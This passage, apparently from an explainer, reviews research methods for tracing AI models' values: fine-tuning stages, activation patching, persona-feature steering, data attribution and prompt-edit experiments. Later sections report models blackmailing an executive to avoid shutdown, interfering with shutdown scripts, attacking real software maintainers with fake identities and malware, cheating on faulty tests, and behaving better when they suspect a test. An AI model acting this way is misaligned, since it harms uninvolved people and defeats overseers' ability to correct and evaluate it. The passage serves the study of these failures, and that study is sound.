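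In a second test, models learned the rules of an invented programming language, "Python 4". Some of the rules appeared only in midtraining. Fine-tuning on code that demonstrated the other rules made the models follow the midtraining-only rules less often.

Midtraining also had less effect when reinforcement learning replaced supervised fine-tuning. The researchers added the parameter changes from midtraining to a released assistant model, Gemma 4 26B. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, on voyages where both motives agreed, charter midtraining made a difference of only 8 points, and models with and without it mostly chose profit. When the model could reason first, its reasoning often included ideas from the charter, sometimes quoted word for word, but it still picked the cheapest crew.

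### What later training can undo

The effect of one stage depends on the others. Charter midtraining added 53 points when the later examples fit both motives, but only 8 when 2% of them favored profit. *Alignment Pretraining* found a similar dependence when identical post-training reversed the ranking of some of its models. An early stage can determine what ambiguous later data teaches, but a small amount of unambiguous data can override that effect.

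How much later data it takes to change a model's values depends on the training method. Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B political preferences by training it on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. A second round of SFT on a roughly even mix of answers could bring every version of the model back to the middle, however partisan. DPO on an even mix changed the models little, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to return to the middle. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning could not restore balance with any mix.

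Two models with the same final preference may also differ in how easily it changes. Liu and colleagues compared models that leaned Democratic after two stages of training. When prompted to ignore earlier instructions and choose the Republican answer, models that had been neutral after the first stage switched on 39% of questions, while those that had already leaned Democratic switched on 14%. Models that had first leaned Republican switched on only 2%, but scaling back the parameter changes from the last stage flipped 59% of their answers, compared with 1% for the models that had leaned Democratic throughout. This difference is partly expected, since the last stage had created their preference, but testing only the finished models' opinions would not have revealed it.

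## What do interventions inside the model show?

Researchers can also test a finished model by changing its activations while it processes a prompt. The parameters stay the same, so researchers use these tests to find which part of the network a behavior depends on.

A language model consists of a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which processes the information at each token separately. An experimenter can change the output of one head or one block, or the whole residual stream at a chosen layer and token.

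### Removing, copying and adding activations

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare several ways of ablating, or disabling, a component:

- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero.
- Mean ablation replaces the output with the component's average over many texts.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the output the component gives on a different prompt.

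Zero has no special meaning inside a network. If a component's output always lies between 9 and 11, setting it to zero is a far bigger change than any prompt would cause, and the model may fail for reasons unrelated to the behavior. Setting it to the mean, 10, removes only what was specific to this prompt. Resampling uses a value that the component actually produces.

Activation patching copies activations between two prompts chosen to differ in one respect. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Paris" and "Rome". The experimenter saves the activations from the first prompt, then runs the second prompt with one of them copied in. If the model completes the second prompt with "Paris", that activation was enough to change the city. The test can detect only what differs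 between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would show where the model represents the language, not the landmark.

Patching works in two directions. Denoising copies a component's activations from a run with the behavior into a run without it, which tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behavior. Noising, or resample ablation, copies them the other way, which tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it.

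Steering adds a direction to the activations instead of copying them from another run. If $h$ is the residual stream and $v$ is a direction associated with a trait, the experimenter replaces $h$ with

$$h'=h+\alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ should strengthen the trait and a negative one should weaken it. A related operation, projection, removes the part of $h$ that lies along $v$.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

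Causal mediation splits the effect of a change into the part that passes through a given component and the part that does not. Pearl illustrates this in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001) with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug's total effect is the change in recovery when patients take it. Its direct effect is the change when they take the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. Its indirect effect is the change when they go without the drug but take as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take.

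No one can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but an experimenter can run a model again on the same prompt with one activation replaced. Write $Y(p,q)$ for the probability of a harmful answer when the model processes prompt $p$ but one component has the activation it would have on prompt $q$. For prompts A and B, the three effects are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total}&=Y(A,A)-Y(B,B),\\
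\text{direct}&=Y(A,B)-Y(B,B),\\
\text{indirect}&=Y(B,A)-Y(B,B).
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose that the four possible runs give these probabilities:

| Prompt | Component's activation from A | Component's activation from B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The probability is 0.80 in run A and 0.10 in run B, so the total effect is 0.70. Copying the component from A into B raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.45, so the indirect effect is 0.35, half the total. Copying it from B into A lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.70, a drop of only 0.10, or one seventh of the total. The direct effect is 0.60, so the direct and indirect effects add up to 0.95, whereas in a linear system they would add up to the total effect of 0.70.

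A backup component can produce this mismatch. Suppose two components respond to the same cue in prompt A, but the second stays inactive as long as the first is working. Prompt B lacks the cue, so copying the first component's activation into that run raises the probability by 0.35 with no contribution from the second. When the experimenter removes the first component from the A run, where the cue is still present, the second becomes active and restores 0.25 of the lost 0.35, so the probability falls by only 0.10.

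The mismatch could also come from measuring probabilities, which barely move when they are close to 0 or 1. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a measure based on logits, such as the log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for two outcomes. On that scale, copying the component in gives 56% of the total effect and copying it out removes 15%, so the choice of scale explains little of the mismatch here. But a second, always-active route could give the same four numbers. To tell it from a backup, the experimenter has to check whether other components change their output after the removal.

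The opposite mismatch appears when a behavior needs two components together. Removing either one destroys the behavior, but restoring only one does not bring it back. In one of Pearl's examples, a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only with aspirin. The drug's direct effect is zero, and its indirect effect is also zero if aspirin alone does nothing, even though the treatment causes the entire recovery.

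### Early uses on gender bias and facts

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to gender bias in GPT-2 models. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. Changing "nurse" to "man" made the ratio of "he" to "she" more than 90 times as high. The paper then measured how much of such effects passed through each attention head or neuron. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and the first six of these heads were in two neighboring middle layers. Many of the other 134 heads also influenced the output, but they worked against the effect.

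The total effect of changing the profession word was 112 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy with random parameters. The bias therefore came from training, but the experiment could not show which training text caused it.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They ran each prompt normally, then with random noise added to the subject's name, and then with the same noise but one activation restored to its value from the normal run. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the original answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at one middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring a feed-forward block's output at that token recovered as much as 6.6 points, compared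 with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall the facts.

### Persona vectors and persona features

Later work applied these methods to traits. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, the method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. It collects activations from two groups of responses, with and without the trait, and subtracts one average from the other:

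$$v=\bar a_{\text{with trait}}-\bar a_{\text{without trait}}.$$

Developers can monitor how far activations move along $v$, or steer with a negative $\alpha$ to suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced.

A persona vector requires someone to name the trait in advance. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched for the relevant directions instead. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, of which only a few are active at once. Each feature has its own direction. They started with 2.1 million features of GPT-4o and narrowed them down in three steps:

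1. They compared each feature's average activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features and measured how often it gave misaligned answers.
3. They kept the 10 features with the strongest effects, after limiting incoherent answers to 10%.

The strongest feature, called "toxic persona", was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Steering toward it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned models. The increase in its activity separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. It was noticeably more active even when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and the models scored 0% on misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only in mixes with at least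 25% bad health advice or 75% insecure code.

No single feature fully explains the fine-tuned models' misbehavior. Steering GPT-4o toward the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, and no fine-tuned model had the same pattern of misbehavior as GPT-4o steered with any single feature.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models. They selected 126 features that had shifted during fine-tuning and whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment, and 25 of these caused misalignment when used for steering. In Gemma 3 27B, one feature raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad data. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best feature reached only 16%, less than fine-tuning produced. The size of a feature's shift did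 not predict how well it worked for steering, so comparing activations before and after fine-tuning can suggest candidates but can't replace the steering test.

Vetter and colleagues also steered misaligned models toward features that the fine-tuning had weakened. Steering toward a feature for the assistant's role lowered the misalignment rate from 22.9% to 1.7% in a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, and steering toward one for polite uncertainty lowered it from 27.5% to 1.3% in Gemma 2. The features that were best at causing misalignment were not always good at suppressing it.

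### Removing a persona during training

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, extracted persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any misalignment training. The model read identical responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the responses were the same, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations during fine-tuning on bad advice, or added them to the original model:

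| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Same, with the persona directions removed throughout training | 0.0% |
| Same, with random directions removed | 27.5% |
| Not fine-tuned, with the persona directions added | Up to 45.4% |

Removing the directions from a fine-tuned model eliminated only 36% of its misalignment. This resembles the mismatch in the worked example, since adding the directions is more than enough to produce the behavior but removing them leaves most of it. Nadaf could not tell whether other parts of the network caused the remaining misalignment or whether the removal was too weak.

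The 0.0% is less impressive than it looks, because the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was trained on. Its score for giving such advice fell from 0.902 to zero. The intervention may have kept the model from learning the bad advice at all, not just from extending it to other subjects.

Steering away from a direction, rather than projecting it out, can reverse the result. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) on a smaller model, in which steering away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training compensated for the steering by pushing the model harder toward the persona. Projection removes the direction without pushing the other way. Drake and Eberstadt ran each condition once.

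### Self-repair after ablation

An ablation test underestimates a component's importance if other components compensate for its loss. Researchers have studied this closely in GPT-2 small on sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The model predicts "Mary", mainly through "name mover" heads that copy the name. When researchers ablate these heads, later heads partly compensate.

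*Copy Suppression* (2023) compared each later head's contribution before and after ablating three name movers. Two heads that normally lower the score of the predicted name accounted for 39% of the repair, because they suppressed less when the prediction was weaker. Other heads that had contributed little began to support the right name. This comparison is needed to distinguish a backup from a second route that was active all along.

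In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair in models of several families and sizes on ordinary text. Its strength varied widely from prompt to prompt, and it sometimes overcorrected. Part of it comes from a rescaling step near the end of the network that brings the residual stream to a standard size. If removing a component shrinks the stream by 10%, this step enlarges everything that remains by about 11%.

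The best defense of ablation is that other components usually restore only part of the lost effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which they restored about 70% of it, close to the 71% in the worked example. The remaining 30% is often large enough to detect. A clear drop after ablation is therefore good evidence that a component matters, though seeing no drop is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Copying the component's output into a run without the behavior can reveal an effect that backup components would hide under ablation.

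### Activations outside the normal range

Ablation and steering can put a network into a state that no prompt would produce, and it may then misbehave simply because it is damaged. In Nadaf's experiment, steering beyond the planned range made so many answers incoherent that the overall misalignment rate fell, although 87% of the coherent answers were misaligned. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how the experimenter counts incoherent answers.

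A patch can also appear to work because it damages the model. Suppose a patch is meant to change a model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", and the experimenter measures the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". "Rome" starts with a high logit, so a patch that scrambles the network will tend to lower it and increase the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each logit separately. They also prefer activations from real prompts to zeros or random noise. With slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, a model may still recover the right answer, which would make the test useless.

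The most convincing reply to this objection is a control with random directions. Vetter and colleagues chose 50 random features per model from those that had shifted most during fine-tuning, and steered with each at several strengths:

| Model | Selected features, average of best rates | Random features, average of best rates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
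| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

In Nadaf's experiment, adding a random vector of the same length caused no misalignment, so disruption alone doesn't explain the results. But the controls can't show that a fine-tuned model reaches the same internal state as a steered one. The 62% that steering produced in Gemma 3 27B, well above the fine-tuning result, suggests the two states may differ.

### Patches that activate an unused route

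Patching along a single direction can change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2023.

Take a component with two activations, $(u,w)$. The first, $u$, is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second, $w$, affects the output but is always 0. The component therefore plays no part in the difference between the prompts. Now patch only the direction $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ from A into B. The activation on A is $(1,0)$, and the one on B is $(-1,0)$. Their projections on $v$ are $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$, so the patch adds $\sqrt2\,v=(1,1)$:

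$$(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1).$$

The patch changed the output by changing $w$ from 0 to 1, but $w$ doesn't hold the model's information about the prompt. That information is in $u$, which doesn't affect the output. An experimenter might still conclude that $v$ carries the information.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that this definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and useful explanations. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. Even if they are right, the toy case suggests a useful check. Copying the whole component from A into B gives $(1,0)$, which leaves the output unchanged. If patching one direction has a large effect but patching the whole component has none, the direction probably works through an unused route.

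### Finding a location and editing it

Meng and colleagues tested their conclusion about facts by editing one of the feed-forward blocks they had identified. Their method, ROME, makes a small change to the block's parameters so that, for example, the model associates the Space Needle with Paris. On a test of 10,000 statements, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, up from 22.2% before editing.

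Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer also reached 99.6%, so that result is weaker support than it looks. A successful edit shows that changing the parameters there can change the answer, not that the fact was stored there. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact and found that the tracing results gave essentially no guidance on which layer was best to edit.

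The edits may also change how the model responds to particular wordings without fully changing the underlying fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) tested ROME on GPT-2 XL and a Llama model. The edits usually worked on the original wording but did much worse when the test reversed the statement or used a synonym. The paper describes the results as sometimes brittle patterns in how the model uses words.

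The best reply to Hase's finding is that tracing shows where information passes through the unedited model, while an edit can override that information anywhere along the route. The finding therefore doesn't refute the tracing results, but it does mean that a successful edit can't confirm them.

Nadaf's results show the same gap for a trait. Removing the persona directions from the activations during fine-tuning prevented misalignment, but preventing the parameters from changing along those directions barely affected the misalignment rate (26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction). The two experiments are not exactly comparable, because Nadaf trained fewer of the parameter matrices in the second. Nadaf also edited a model's parameters to remove the directions. Bringing the misalignment back took no more steering than before, so the edit had not removed what carried the misalignment.

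### Several explanations for one network

Even when every intervention has the predicted effect, another explanation may fit the results equally well. For example, a network might output 1 only when exactly one of two inputs, $a$ and $b$, is 1. It might check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it might check separately for "$a$ but not $b$" and "$b$ but not $a$". These procedures always give the same output but have different intermediate steps.

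In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied small networks trained on logical functions like this one. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behavior, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that passed tests based on interventions. That year Denis Sutter and colleagues examined causal abstraction, which tests whether changing part of a network has the same effect as changing the corresponding step in a proposed algorithm. They proved, under fairly general assumptions, that any algorithm can be matched to any network if the translation between the two can be arbitrarily complex. In one experiment, they perfectly matched an algorithm for the name-prediction task to language models with random parameters, even though those models cannot do the task.

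Experimenters can avoid the extreme case by allowing only simple translations, such as a single direction for each concept, but then they have to assume that the network represents concepts that simply. They can also test an explanation on prompts and interventions that weren't used to find it. Many safety uses don't require a unique explanation. If steering away from a feature reliably reduces harmful answers, a developer can use that steering without knowing whether "toxic persona" is the right description of the feature. Calling the feature the reason for the model's behavior is a stronger claim and needs more evidence.

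### From a component back to the training data

All these experiments show what inside the model produces a behavior, but they don't show which training led to it. Nadaf found the persona directions in the model before it was fine-tuned on bad advice, so that fine-tuning did not create them. But the model had already been trained as an assistant, so the directions could have come from pretraining or from that later training.

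Vetter and colleagues tried to trace their features further back, to pretraining data. The developers of the four models had not published this data, so the researchers searched a million web documents from Olmo 3's corpus instead. The documents that most strongly activated the features included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

Fine-tuning models on documents chosen this way, after cleaning up the text and adding a suitable user request to each, never produced more than 4.6% misaligned answers, and at that rate 32% of the answers were incoherent. When a language model used the same documents as inspiration for new requests and responses, Gemma 3 27B trained on these gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% when the inspiration came from random documents. The subject matter therefore contributed to misalignment, but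 only when a language model had rewritten it as an assistant's responses.

This shows that strongly activating a feature is different from teaching the behavior, but it doesn't rule out the documents as the source of the features. Pretraining on text about villains might create a feature that only assistant-style examples later connect to the model's own role. Vetter and colleagues describe their attribution as correlational, and they could not afford to pretrain a model without such documents.

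In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (January 2026), Chen, Luo and Pan linked a model component to its training data, then tested the link by retraining. They used an influence function with EK-FAC, but replaced the loss on a reply with a measure of how well one component performs its function, and included only that component's parameters.

Induction heads continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, an induction head makes "B" more likely. The highest-scoring examples for these heads were full of repetition, such as LaTeX, XML and strings of meaningless characters. Different induction heads shared many of these examples, while other kinds of heads shared far fewer of them.

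Chen and colleagues then retrained Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters, keeping the original data order and random seeds but changing the data during the period when the heads form. Ignoring the highest-scoring examples, at most 10% of the data, delayed or weakened the heads. Repeating those examples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with an equal number of random examples had almost no effect, so the scores had identified data that did influence the heads.

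The induction heads ended up about equally strong whichever examples the researchers removed or repeated. In the smallest model, the heads kept developing even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the examples for part of the training. Chen and colleagues conclude that induction heads come from the training data as a whole, and that the top-ranked examples mostly affect how quickly the heads form. Testing only the finished model would have shown little effect from removing those examples.

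The removals also weakened the models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text, and the repetitions strengthened it. This supports the theory that induction heads are responsible for that ability, though repetitive text might also teach it in other ways. The scores capture less than the retraining does, because they count an example's direct effect on a head but not its effect through the earlier components the head depends on.

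Induction heads are far simpler than values, and researchers can measure them precisely. Chen and colleagues examined the top-ranked examples for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain those models, because it would have taken too much compute.

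## What does changing one detail of the prompt reveal about a model's motives?

Experiments on training data and activations need access that outsiders often lack, but anyone who can send a model prompts can run a simpler test. The experimenter writes a scenario, changes one fact in it, runs both versions many times and compares how often the behavior occurs in each.

A single run may not show how a model usually behaves. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed several incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In one, a research model stopped as soon as it realized that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually kept attacking.

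If the behavior occurs in a share $p_1$ of $n$ runs with the fact and $p_0$ of $n$ runs without it, the estimated effect is $p_1-p_0$, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}.$$

If each version is run 100 times and the behavior appears in 50% of runs with one and 35% with the other, the effect is 15 points, with a standard error of about 7 points. More runs would shrink the error, but only for those two exact prompts. To find out whether the effect depends on the wording, the experimenter has to rewrite both versions several times.

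If changing one detail of a prompt reliably changes a model's behavior, the behavior depends on that detail in that scenario. This doesn't identify the motive, because several motives may lead to the same change. Suppose an assistant sabotages a project only when the project will replace it. It might be protecting itself or the goal it was given, or it might be acting as an AI in a story would. Telling these explanations apart requires further edits, such as making the replacement pursue the same goal. Even strong evidence for one motive wouldn't show which training produced it.

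### The blackmail scenario

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models with edits of this kind. In their best-known scenario, an AI assistant handles a company's email and is given the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. It learns from the messages that an executive who wants to take the company in another direction will shut it down that afternoon, and that the executive is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs.

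The scenario contains two possible reasons for blackmail, a conflict over goals and a threat of replacement, so Lynch and colleagues varied them. Models still used blackmail when the replacement would pursue the same goal. In a separate scenario about leaking confidential documents, a goal conflict could be enough without any threat to the model. With neither, the models almost never misbehaved. This again looks like overdetermination, since an experimenter who removed only the goal conflict from the blackmail scenario might have concluded that such conflicts don't matter.

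The result when the replacement shared the model's goal counts against the idea that the models cared only about that goal. It fits self-preservation, but it also fits a model continuing the plot it was given. The emails present a secret alongside a deadline, and Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that this might make the model feel it ought to use the secret. The rates are also weak evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic describes its follow-up simulations from summer 2026 as an active search for such failures under controlled conditions.

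### When the model says it is in a test

Lynch and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It then used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it said it was in a test. People often cite this gap as evidence that the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested.

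That may be true, but the gap is a correlation. Every run started from the same prompt, and the researchers didn't control which statement the model wrote. Something else in the model's reasoning could have affected both the statement and the action.

For example, suppose that the model happens to reason cautiously in half of its runs:

| Reasoning | Says it is in a test | Blackmails |
|---|---|---|
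| Cautious | 80% | 10% |
| Not cautious | 20% | 50% |

Suppose also that within each row the statement has no effect on the action. The blackmail rate is still 18% in runs with the "test" statement and 42% in runs without it, and caution accounts for the entire 24-point gap.

To turn this into an intervention, researchers would have to change the model's belief that it is being tested. They could add or remove signs of a test in the prompt, or write a statement of that belief into the model's reasoning and let the model continue. Both methods have problems. For example, a sign of a test may also change what the task seems to require.

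### Shutdown and conflicting instructions

Changing one detail of a prompt can sometimes decide between two explanations of a model's behavior. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, reported that some models interfered with a script that was about to shut them down before they had finished a series of math problems. Many people took this for self-preservation.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, proposed that models might interfere with a shutdown because their instructions are ambiguous. The prompt asked the model to complete the problems and also to allow the shutdown, without making clear which mattered more. A model that put the task first would interfere even if it had no interest in its own survival. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda added that allowing the shutdown took priority, even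 if this left problems unfinished, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 stopped interfering.

Clarifying the instruction is a good test because a model with a strong drive to survive should resist however clear the instruction is, while a model that resisted only because the instruction was unclear should comply. But compliance wouldn't rule out a weak preference for survival that gives way to a clear order.

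The result also doesn't hold for every model. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade found that some models still interfered when the instructions explicitly told them not to. Models interfered more often when the prompt warned them that they would never run again. This is some evidence for a survival motive, though the warning may also suggest to the model that it is expected to resist. Surprisingly, models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than in the user's message.

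### Replays of an attack on real people

An unplanned case to study arose in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into an unrelated software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

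Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so it might have attacked because it thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another system simulated the internet.

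Even with all 16 edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run. It had noticed the new information. In separate runs, the researchers stopped and asked it about the attack. After about four edits on average, it more often than not answered that attacking would cause harm and was outside the exercise.

Mistaken identity is therefore a poor explanation of the attack, at least from that point on. But the change in the prompt may still have had an effect even though it did not lower the rate, because the underlying tendency to attack can weaken while the observed rate stays at 100%. If the log-odds of attacking fell from 10 to 6, the probability would fall only from 99.995% to 99.75%, and a few dozen runs could not show the difference.

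Adding an explicit prohibition did make a large difference. When the researchers put a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" in the summary along with the 16 edits, the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, though they found it concerning that it attacked at all. The facts that would justify the prohibition had not stopped any attacks on their own.

### When the replay begins

Anthropic ran its own replays and got a different result at an earlier point in the transcript. The table combines AISI's and Anthropic's results, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

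| Start of the replay | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the attack (AISI) | 16 edits about the real maintainer | Attacked in every run |
| Just before the attack (AISI) | The same, plus a section forbidding the attack | Attacked in 12% |
| Early (Anthropic) | None | Began the attack in 83% |
| Early (Anthropic) | Model's earlier reasoning now notes possible harm to real people | Began the attack in 13% |
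| Middle or late (Anthropic) | None | Stopped in 2% |
| Middle or late (Anthropic) | Transcript now shows that the developers are real | Stopped in 5% |

Anthropic suggests that the model builds up a kind of "momentum". This is plausible, and AISI similarly found that the further Mythos 5 got into the task, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. But Anthropic's early edits changed the model's own reasoning, while its late edits changed the evidence about the developers, so the edits differed in content as well as timing. A model may act more readily on a worry it seems to have raised itself than on a fact in its surroundings. Making the same edit at every point would separate the two explanations.

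The exercise itself may also have contributed. Its instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route, which according to Anthropic made an honest solution very difficult or impossible. Replays with corrected instructions could measure how much this mattered. Anthropic doesn't treat the mistake as an excuse. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes its verdict of "a serious failure of alignment".

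In the incidents from Anthropic's September assessment, changing details affected one model's behavior much more than another's. In one incident, Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic made a simulation seem less likely, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

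Together with AISI's results, this suggests that information about what is allowed affects these models more than information about who would be hurt. The comparison is rough because a heading in capitals is hard to miss, and we have no common scale for the strength of an edit.

AISI's researchers go further and suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", probably to finish its task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often gave invalid arguments, all favoring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This pattern is better evidence of bias than a single wrong belief. However, AISI cautions that the reasoning may have caused the attack or merely justified a strategy the model was already following (Tech Times UK, *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack*, 2026).

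### Effects of how researchers ask

The gap between what a model answers and what it does also depends on what it is asked. In the AISI replays, six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

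In the earlier incident, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of the model single results from its interactions with the network, without the rest of the transcript. The copies were much more likely to take these results as signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. Anthropic first took the model's statements that it was in a simulation as evidence of what it believed, but now says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

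### An unintended cue

Changing one fact in a prompt often changes something else. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, caught this problem by running a further experiment. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the test. A cheating agent wrote code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

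Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams of 4 or 16, whose members could read a shared record of one another's work, 33% cheated in the first round. The record was still empty in that round, so the agents could not have been responding to anything their teammates did.

Vaid traced the difference to one sentence, which appeared only in the team instructions and said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated, so the cheating did not require a team. The sentence only described how the system handled code, but the agents may have read it as permission, or as a sign that passing the tests mattered more than the rule.

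Teammates did have an effect from the second round on, when agents could look up their teammates' earlier code in the record, along with a label for whether it had passed. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. They may have learned how to cheat from the example, or taken it as a sign that cheating was normal in that setting. As with the blackmail scenario, the experiment identifies a condition that strongly affects the behavior but doesn't establish why.

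### Awareness of being tested

All these experiments assume that a model treats the scenario roughly as it would treat a real one. If the model thinks its targets are simulated, it may attack because it expects no one to get hurt, and the test will overestimate how dangerous it is. But if it thinks researchers are testing its alignment, it may behave well for that reason, and the test will underestimate the danger.

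Järviniemi and colleagues found both in a larger evaluation, which put eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. They counted how often each model reached the last stage of an attack on an outsider:

| Developer | Model | Reached the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
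| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. This makes its 32% hard to interpret, and the researchers left it out of their analysis of the replays for the same reason. They don't think such suspicions excuse an attack, since the exercise's rules also applied in the simulation. The original incident also shows that a model can call people simulated when they are real.

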